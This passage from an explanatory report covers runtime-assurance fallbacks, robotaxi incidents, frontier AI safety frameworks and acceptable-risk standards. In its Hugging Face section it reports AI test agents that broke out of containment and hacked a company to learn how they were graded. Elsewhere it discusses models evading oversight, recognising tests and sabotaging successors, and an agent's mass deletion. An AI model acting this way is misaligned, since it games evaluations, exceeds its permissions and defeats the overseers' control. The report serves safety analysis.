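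d = vt + v²/(2a) = (20 × 0.4) + 40 = 48 metres

The monitor has to switch as soon as a check finds the lorry less than 48 metres away, 2.4 seconds before the van would hit it. If the AI is still in control at 45 metres, a camera would show nothing wrong, but the van can no longer stop in time. A monitor that looks only for broken rules will therefore always switch too late. Hobbs and colleagues likewise distinguish states that break no rule yet from states from which the system can still avoid breaking one.

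The 48 metres is calculated for an AI that holds its speed until the brakes engage. If the AI might be accelerating at 2 metres per second squared until then, the distance rises to just over 51 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set such a margin, which is to multiply the fastest possible rate of change in the system's state by the time between checks. The margin must be far larger when a person takes over, because a remote operator who took an extra five seconds to understand the scene and brake would need to take control 148 metres away.

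All of these figures depend on how hard the van can brake. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the van needs 88 metres to stop. A monitor that still assumed a dry road would switch at 48 metres, as designed, and the van would hit the lorry at about 51 km/h. The proof behind a runtime-assurance system applies to a model of the machine, and it no longer holds when the machine or the road differs too much from that model.

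### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked too late, hit her and ran over her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next few seconds from reports that Cruise commissioned. The car came to rest 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again to pull over, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, by which time the car was already moving.

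Pulling over was one of the software's two fallbacks after a collision. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the software either moved the car out of traffic or kept it still, depending on the type of collision. It misclassified this one as a side impact, so it moved the car. Koopman's account agrees but includes much that the recall report omits. The recall report says the car pulled the woman forward but gives no distance or speed, and it does not mention that a camera had her lower legs in view throughout. According to Koopman, Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging.

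A much cruder safeguard stopped the car. One wheel spun because the woman's body was resisting it, and the software responded to the loss of grip by slowing the car to a halt. It still had not recognised that anyone was there. Without this safeguard, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

In the van example, the monitor has the distance to the lorry, but the Cruise software had to choose a fallback using the same perception that had just lost track of a pedestrian. One fault therefore produced both the late braking and the wrong response afterwards. A better manoeuvre would not have solved this problem. Koopman argues that no car should move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including under the car, and that a short wait for remote staff is worth the blocked lane. NHTSA (2023) likewise warned that further movement can increase the risk of injury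 or cause another crash.

Cruise changed its software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for ordinary test driving to reveal reliably. Staying still was also harmful here, because the car finally stopped with a tyre on the woman's leg. Emergency crews asked the remote staff to keep it there until they could free her.

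### The San Francisco power cut

Koopman suggests that Cruise's designers may have been in a hurry to clear the road because the public had criticised robotaxis for blocking it. Waymo's cars caused this kind of obstruction two years later, when a substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a backlog of requests delayed the replies and added to the congestion.

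In January, Waymo (2026) gave its state regulator fuller figures, counting 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later. Waymo said that more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and that some stops were unrelated to dark signals.

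SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gave a harsher account after a public hearing in March 2026. It said people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The 63 retrievals are consistent with Waymo's filing, since they are about 4% of the 1,593 stops. The authority also said that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which conflicts with the filing, probably because it mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

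Waymo's 96% figure is accurate as far as anyone can tell, but a car that blocks a junction for 40 minutes and then drives away counts as a success. The useful measure would be how long the cars obstructed traffic. At the hearing, the company's representatives declined to give that figure or to say how many remote staff there were for each car.

Fortune (2025) quoted Koopman as calling the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems fair, since each car did roughly what its designers intended. But asking a person for help, a fallback that works for a single car, fails when hundreds of cars need help for the same reason. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) suggests that poor sorting and assignment of requests could make the delays spiral, and notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. The power cut also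 disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The outage therefore increased the cars' need for help while making help harder to reach.

Waymo's remedy is to tell its cars when a district has lost power, so that they request human checks less often. This is sensible after 7,000 crossings, but it gives up some human oversight and covers only power cuts. In July 2026, after the holiday gridlock, San Francisco's mayor asked California for statewide standards on robotaxis in emergencies and at major events, according to *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November several Waymo cars got stuck again, on flooded streets, and the company paused its service.

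A rule that a car must always wait for human approval before moving would have spared the woman in 2023 some of her injuries, but it would have made the 2025 jam worse. A rule that the car must wait after a collision and otherwise clear the road would handle both cases. That rule would fail in a serious earthquake, when there would be collisions and perhaps no network for requesting approval. Cars would then need to detect for themselves whether anyone was underneath, which Cruise's car could not do.

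Official records may not capture the problem either. In April 2026, the engineering society SAE noted that the draft UN rules for driverless vehicles would not require companies to report a car that stopped as designed but in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

### What a fallback costs

The delivery van's fallback limits its speed. If the van can see only 48 metres ahead on a wet road, it has to keep to about 52 km/h, however well the AI drives. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. The AI may operate only where engineers have certified that the backup can recover, so a weak or poorly analysed backup limits even a capable AI. They propose preparing several backups and choosing between them according to the situation, though this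 gives engineers more to verify.

People may also disable a fallback that intervenes unnecessarily, and then it can't protect them. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Its designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. They aimed for it to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible.

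Spare capacity is expensive because it is idle most of the time. Suppose 800 robotaxis each need one minute of remote help every two hours. About seven people would be busy on average. If a blackout makes each car ask every ten minutes, the number rises to 80, and a company that employs all 80 will have more than 70 of them waiting on a normal day. The company could instead train other staff to step in, or withdraw cars early. Either would cost less than a permanent reserve, but early withdrawal relies on somebody noticing that requests are rising. Waymo has added an automatic alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals.

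If the fallback is a person, that person needs regular practice. After almost a year of AI control, the staff who used to run the ENEOS distillation column by hand will probably be slower at it, and new staff may never have learned. They would also have to take over at a difficult time, since a controller usually disengages when conditions are unusual. The plant could schedule regular manual shifts. If people ran the column 5% of the time, the plant would lose roughly 5% of the AI's savings. That seems a small loss, though calm shifts would not prepare staff well for an emergency.

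An expensive backup is not necessarily independent of the AI. If it uses the AI's sensors, maps or power supply, it can fail along with the AI. Auto GCAS depends on the aircraft's navigation, and Hobbs and colleagues note that a bad enough navigation fault could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The system is therefore not allowed to act if a subsystem it relies on has failed. This prevents that manoeuvre but leaves an unconscious pilot without a rescue.

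Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that a second AI can serve as the backup without being verified in advance, if its output is checked while the system runs. In their case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. This solves only part of the problem, because the checks still depend on an accurate model of how the aircraft move, just as the van's monitor depended on the grip of the road.

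### Fallback for general-purpose agents

Dai and colleagues propose a similar ladder of responses for AI agents in business operations. If an agent breaches a hard limit, fewer actions are open to it. Repeated breaches switch it to a conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, a person must authorise each commitment. For some jobs, the conservative policy already exists. An agent that manages a warehouse's stock can fall back on the decades-old rule of ordering just enough to bring each item back up to a fixed level. The rule will waste some money, but it is simple enough for anyone to check.

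The monitor is harder to reproduce for an AI agent. What happens to a van depends on a few numbers, such as its speed, its distance from the lorry and the grip of its tyres. No equation predicts what will follow from an email to a supplier or a change to a customer's contract. A monitor for an agent can check narrower facts, such as whether a payment is within a limit, whether the agent is working in the staging environment and whether a recent backup exists. These checks would have caught the PocketOS deletion, but they do not prove that the agent can still reach a safe state. A second language model could assess the email, but it may miss the same problems as the first, and nobody can verify it the way engineers verify a braking rule.

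Pausing is a good fallback for an agent writing code nobody uses yet, but a worse one for an agent halfway through moving a live database, because some customers' records may be in the old copy and some in the new. The safe states are at the beginning and the end of the move, so the operator needs a script, written and tested beforehand, that can finish the job or roll it back without the agent. Nobody can write that script in advance if the agent invents the procedure as it goes.

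Handing over to people also works less well as the number of agents grows. A company that runs 500 agents on one model can lose them all to a single outage or bad update, and its staff then face the same surge of requests that Waymo's staff did. Switching to another supplier's model would help with an outage, but it would help less with a malicious document that can mislead both models.

Some jobs have no simple automatic fallback like an aircraft's wings-level pull-up. Suppose a hospital network uses an agent overnight to find beds for critically ill patients. The agent phones wards, weighs conflicting accounts and arranges ambulances. No fixed rule can do that work, and a patient could die if it paused. The only real fallback is to keep enough experienced coordinators on shift to take over within minutes, but their salaries may use up most of the money the network had hoped to save.

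## Capability thresholds and the frameworks of AI developers

The hospital network can keep coordinators on shift, but it did not train the model behind its agent and cannot easily find out what else that model can do. The model's developer can find out at least some of this before anyone buys the agent, and its frontier safety framework sets out how it will look for the most dangerous abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

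### How a capability threshold works

In its framework, an AI developer names an ability that could lead to severe harm, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards or a halt if a model has it. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the promise takes effect.

OpenAI's definition of Critical, its highest threshold for cyberattacks, is typical. A model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. No test score corresponds exactly to "many" or "well-defended", so someone has to judge whether a model meets the definition. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this threshold. That is weaker than finding that Astra had reached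 it, but a developer that waits for proof may find out too late that a model has crossed the threshold.

Models improve between tests, so Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds, which are meant to flag a model before it reaches a dangerous level of capability. For example, if a model's score on a dangerous ability rises by 5 points a month and tests are three months apart, the alert threshold has to be at least 15 points below the dangerous level. If progress doubles in speed, the margin has to grow to 30 points, or the tests have to come every six weeks. Google allows for both adjustments. It also allows staff to reset the alert if they conclude that the model is still far from the dangerous level, so an alert does not always lead to new safeguards.

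Evaluators have to find the most a model can do, because an attacker may try harder than they did. They give the model tools and extra computing power, and sometimes test a version that refuses fewer requests. Such a test can itself be a high-stakes operation, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026.

### Earlier proposals

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. In May 2024, 25 researchers, including Bengio, Hinton and Yao, argued in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science*, that governments had to be involved as well. They asked companies for "if-then commitments", which are specific safety measures to take if specific dangerous abilities are found. They wanted outsiders to scrutinise these commitments and regulators to turn the best of them into standards for everyone. For exceptionally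 capable future models, they wanted governments to be ready to license development, halt it if worrying abilities appeared, and restrict AI's autonomy in important social roles. Developers adopted the if-then commitments, but their frameworks mostly leave it to others to restrict autonomy in particular roles, which is a matter of deployment.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos, Roger and colleagues, 2025) borrowed more from older industries and proposed four components. The first three, risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, and risk treatment, largely match the steps of ISO 31000. Identification includes looking for harms that nobody has yet listed, and analysis translates the developer's risk tolerance into measurable thresholds. The fourth component, risk governance, establishes who makes decisions, who checks and who is accountable for the result.

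Campos and colleagues' most useful idea is to pair an indicator of the danger with an indicator of the safeguard. For example, if a model can complete half of a set of expert hacking tasks, the developer's security must be good enough to keep out a well-funded criminal group. The developer chooses each pair so that the remaining risk stays within its stated tolerance. Campos and colleagues want most of this work to happen before the final training run, when changing course is easiest.

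By that standard, the current frameworks are lopsided because they describe dangerous abilities in some detail but are much vaguer about how good the safeguards have to be. In February 2026, Anthropic made its framework even less specific about safeguards for future models. It replaced fixed lists of controls, which it had found too rigid, with a recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained.

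### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as current on 2 December. The latest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) appears to date from April 2025, although OpenAI has promised changes. Google's framework is at version 3.1, from April 2026. All three cover biological and chemical weapons, but the parts more relevant to autonomous systems concern AI that does AI research, the use of models inside the company, and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

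| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI that does AI research | It could replace all research staff at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles | High: every researcher has the equivalent of a strong mid-career assistant. Critical: a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Progress accelerates "substantially", or AI could replace any research team at similar cost |
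| Misalignment | A separate threshold, based on ability, reliance and access | No separate tracked category, but safeguards that apply in some cases | A lower "tracked" level for stealth and awareness of its situation |
| Internal use | Risk reports cover some internal models, and staff aim to log all critical AI development | Misalignment safeguards in some cases, with wider monitoring since August 2026 | Review before "high-risk" internal deployment |
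| Main measures | Filters on use, security, monitoring, alignment tests, outside review | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Security levels, monitoring, safety training, a safety case at critical levels |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, whom the board can overrule | An unnamed "governance function" |

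Anthropic's misalignment threshold is unusual because much of it concerns how people use the model. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Such a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The same model without that access would not meet the threshold. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety.

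Google's equivalent depends on whether the model can discover relevant facts about its setting and get around basic oversight. Once a model reaches that level, Google periodically reviews the risk, including the risk from internal use. However, its requirement to reduce residual risk to an acceptable level applies to release and high-risk internal deployment, and explicitly not to further development. A test run would probably count as development, so the requirement would probably not cover the phase in which OpenAI's accident occurred.

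The wording of OpenAI's rule on internal use has been disputed. Fortune (2026) reported that in February safety experts accused OpenAI of skipping required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High for cyberattacks. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model had not shown it. A developer can leave such a rule unused for a long time if it decides both whether a model has this autonomy and what evidence would show it. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports two researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, as saying that in many cases AI companies had not deployed safeguards for internal use.

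### Who may order a pause

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, make the final decision on whether to go ahead. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models pose the risk anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead over every competitor in developing a highly capable model, or if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances, but it does not promise to do so.

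Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that commitment, reasoning that if only careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace. This reasoning is coherent, but every developer can use it, and if they all do, none will stop. OpenAI has a similar but milder clause. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall risk does not rise.

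At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and leadership decides. At Google, models that reach a threshold need approval from "the appropriate governance function" before external or high-risk internal deployment, but the framework does not identify that function. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reasonably calls the framework's governance section thin and objects to the reliance on internal judgement. None of the three companies gives an outside body the power to order a pause.

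### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had compromised its infrastructure. OpenAI then found that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing versions of these models that refused fewer hacking requests than usual. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find out how the evaluation was grading them.

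OpenAI had rated Sol as High for cyberattacks, one level below Critical. It had not run its monitoring on the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The agents reportedly worked independently for days, which also makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that its models lack long-range autonomy.

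OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the company's response. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires stronger isolation from the internet and other internal systems for high-risk work. It also requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. Previously it had concentrated on internal deployments and the most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

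These rules give ordinary staff a role in pausing work. If the monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble, so up to an hour may pass before the agents stop. That would be much better than several days, but an agent like the one at PocketOS would have finished hundreds of deletions by then, so only the isolation can help with failures that fast.

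Astra played no part in the breach, but OpenAI's work on it raised a related problem. The *Preparedness Framework* calls for a halt to development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified safeguards that match that level. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might be at that level, imposed its strictest security requirements, and let the Astra work that met them continue while much of the rest stayed paused. It has since released Astra. The threshold clearly had some effect, since the pauses delayed research and cost a great deal, but OpenAI itself wrote the conditions for resuming work.

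OpenAI plans to revise its framework to cover training as well as deployment. Other developers have reason to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its models had also broken into real systems during evaluations.

### Anthropic meets its research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met by progress alone, without any accident. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling of the earlier rate at which AI abilities improved, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the change. Anthropic's example of the earlier rate is a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling that rate means making two such years of progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than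 an 18-fold one.

The definition does not necessarily cover AI tools that make every researcher twice as productive, because experiments also need computing power and progress may still not double. It also excludes cases in which AI tools only keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed by half. Anthropic wants to detect the start of a process in which AI speeds up AI development and the acceleration continues, but it concedes that this has been hard to define. It revised the wording in both April and July 2026.

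On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing with the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold. The company based this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models, according to the filing as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because the filing is about the direction of the company's research and the earlier statement is about a single model.

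METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, received extensive internal data from Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the filing, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In a companion assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Readers cannot fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

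Meeting the threshold does not trigger an automatic halt. Anthropic would have to delay only if it were clearly ahead, or if its competitors were all demonstrably safer. Its plans for this stage include ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, systematic alignment tests and published risk reports with outside review. The duty to obtain a full outside review applies to heavily redacted reports that cover a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses the research threshold. If Anthropic crosses the threshold on the basis of expectations but its newest model does not, it is unclear from the wording whether the duty has begun. Anthropic could remove the doubt by treating the November statement as sufficient.

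### METR's review of the misalignment case

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm, and that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also argues that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from most of the remaining risks. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

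On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They believed this mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

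A low risk rating may not last long if it depends on a model's limited ability. Whether a model would attempt serious sabotage matters less if it could not carry it out unnoticed. Each improvement in ability weakens that argument, and the company found in November that improvements were coming faster. The rating would then depend more on the safeguards and the evidence about the model's aims, which are the parts of the case that METR trusted least.

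The review has limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had doubted Anthropic's reasoning before, finding in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026).

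Better access would help, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to do well on such tests. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but nobody can yet say with confidence what result would be good enough.

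### What the law requires

Developers first adopted these frameworks voluntarily, but some governments now require them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. They must publish a framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

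New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, developers above the same revenue level must publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and imposes similar duties. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

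The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it gain a recognised way to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models must define levels of risk and say in advance which they will accept. They must send regulators a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, and must normally use external evaluators. If they find the risk unacceptable, they must act, for instance by restricting or withholding the model. This requirement is the closest any of these rules comes to a compulsory halt, though the developer still makes the first judgement about whether the risk is acceptable.

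The Hugging Face breach is a hard case for the American approach because it may fall outside California's definition of a critical safety incident. The definition mostly requires death, injury or the realisation of a catastrophic risk, and nobody was hurt in the breach. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but not during an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. The agents were taking part in a test of hacking ability, so this exception may apply. The European code, by contrast, requires a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

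California holds developers to frameworks they write themselves, which gives them a reason to promise little. A commitment to keep risk at an "acceptable" level is much harder to violate than a commitment to stop at a precise score. Anthropic already keeps its compliance documents for laws such as SB 53 separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Outside audits should make evasion harder, but they will not add much if auditors can check only whether a company followed its own vague policy.

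### What a model's abilities show about a deployment

Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds for a model give little information about a particular deployment. A hospital's bed-finding agent could be far below every threshold and still cause a death by losing track of one patient. A model above the Critical level for cyberattacks could safely manage a warehouse if its only permission were to reorder stock. OpenAI's framework also concerns harm on a scale that few hospitals or warehouses could cause, namely thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

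Starting with the model lets developers use one test to rule out a danger across thousands of deployments that they will never see. Google defines its critical levels as the minimum abilities that a model needs to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable routes. If a model lacks an ability that a route requires, no customer can use it to cause harm by that route, however carelessly they deploy it. The test works only for harms that require a rare ability, which the PocketOS deletion did not, and for routes that somebody has thought of.

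A second reason is that models do not always stay where their developers put them. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can remove the safeguards and use the model for anything, however safely the original customer deployed it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well people can see what it is doing, and whether the developer will hold it back. Amodei has an interest in the outcome as Anthropic's chief executive, but an operator controls none of these factors.

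The Hugging Face breach gives some support to each side. Agents without considerable hacking ability could not have broken in, but even these agents would have done no damage if the containment had held, and people might have stopped them early if the monitoring had been running. Kapoor and Narayanan, who seek a middle ground with security specialists, note that AI safety researchers have largely treated the recent incidents as a crisis of alignment. Restrictions on the model make most sense if the main fault lies in what the agents were trying to do, while the setting needs more attention if the main fault lies in the containment. OpenAI is working on both, and its new rule combines them sensibly, since a model's ability determines when the extra precautions apply and most of those precautions concern its surroundings.

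Anthropic's misalignment threshold goes further by including access and reliance in its definition. Operators could do the same on a smaller scale. For example, a power company might require a new assessment whenever an agent gains permission to operate switches, even if the model has not changed. The company would still want the developer's results because they indicate how much damage the agent could do if its restrictions failed, but they would not show how often it misreads a faulty sensor or what it does when a colleague gives it contradictory instructions. To find that out, the company would need to test the agent on its own equipment and conduct a hazard analysis of who can stop the agent and how they would know when to do so.

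## Acceptable risk and the evidence needed to show it

Suppose the power company tests its agent and finds that it misreads a faulty sensor once in every 5,000 readings. To decide whether to use the agent, the company also needs a risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk, stated in advance, that it will accept in return for the benefit. It then needs evidence that the agent stays within that tolerance. For the rarest failures, gathering that evidence through testing alone could take hundreds of thousands of years.

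### Risk tolerance and capability thresholds

A risk tolerance is a limit on harm, such as "no more than one chance in 10,000 a year that the agent cuts power to a hospital." It differs from a capability threshold, which marks a level of ability, such as "able to break into well-defended systems without human help."

Estimating the risk posed by an AI system's ability also requires estimating factors such as who would use the ability, how often, and how much harm would follow. Developers mostly skip this step. Ziosi and colleagues point out that safeguards then become hard to justify or adjust, because nobody has linked them to a particular accident.

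Many developers also judge a new model by its marginal risk, the extra risk compared with a baseline such as their previous model or a competitor's. European transport regulation uses a similar comparison but requires a new system to pose no more risk than the best existing ones, so risk should not rise over time. AI developers choose their own baselines and can accept a small increase each time. If each release is 10% riskier than the one before, ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6 (1.1^10), though each looked acceptable when it came out.

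In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies have to prove that they meet it. AI developers largely do both themselves, even under the European code of practice.

### Numbers in older industries

The best-known figure for acceptable risk comes from civil aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, says that a catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. "Catastrophic" means that two or more people would die, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The guidance allows less severe failures to happen more often.

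| Failure condition | Typical effect on people | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths | About 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion limit comes from rough estimates. In the 1960s, British officials certifying Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that system faults should cause no more than one severe accident in ten million hours. Checking that total across every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share (10⁻⁷ ÷ 100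 = 10⁻⁹).

The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, will fly 90 million hours. A single condition at the limit has about a 9% chance of occurring in that fleet, but 100 such conditions would cause about nine accidents. The FAA says the figures are not accident-rate goals, and it does not rely on them alone. No single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable, and a manufacturer cannot rely on a good calculation if experience shows that the failure can happen.

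The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first set safety goals for people living near reactors. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts the Commission's 1986 decision that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% each to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident and to the local risk of fatal cancer. Deaths outside the plant are hard to calculate, so in 1990 the Commission endorsed a simpler benchmark, a probability of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. At that rate, the world's roughly 400 reactors would have one damaged core every 25 years, though a sound containment building can keep most of the radioactive material inside.

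According to the NRC history, the Commission thought core-damage estimates too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements and used the core-damage figure mainly to judge whether its regulations were strict enough. This contradicts Behrens and Özcan, who say operators must demonstrate that figure.

British law depends less on numbers. Employers must reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The leading case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), concerned the roof and sides of a road in a mine. According to the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave a measure out only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

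Suppose a machine guard would cut one worker's annual risk of death from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 for 20 years. On average, it would prevent 0.018 deaths (0.0009 × 20). If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £36,000. The employer would probably have to fit a guard that cost £60,000 but not one that cost £5 million. The HSE gives no formula for when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit, though it expects employers to spend proportionately more when the risk is greater. An employer cannot justify leaving out a safety measure by arguing that it can't afford it.

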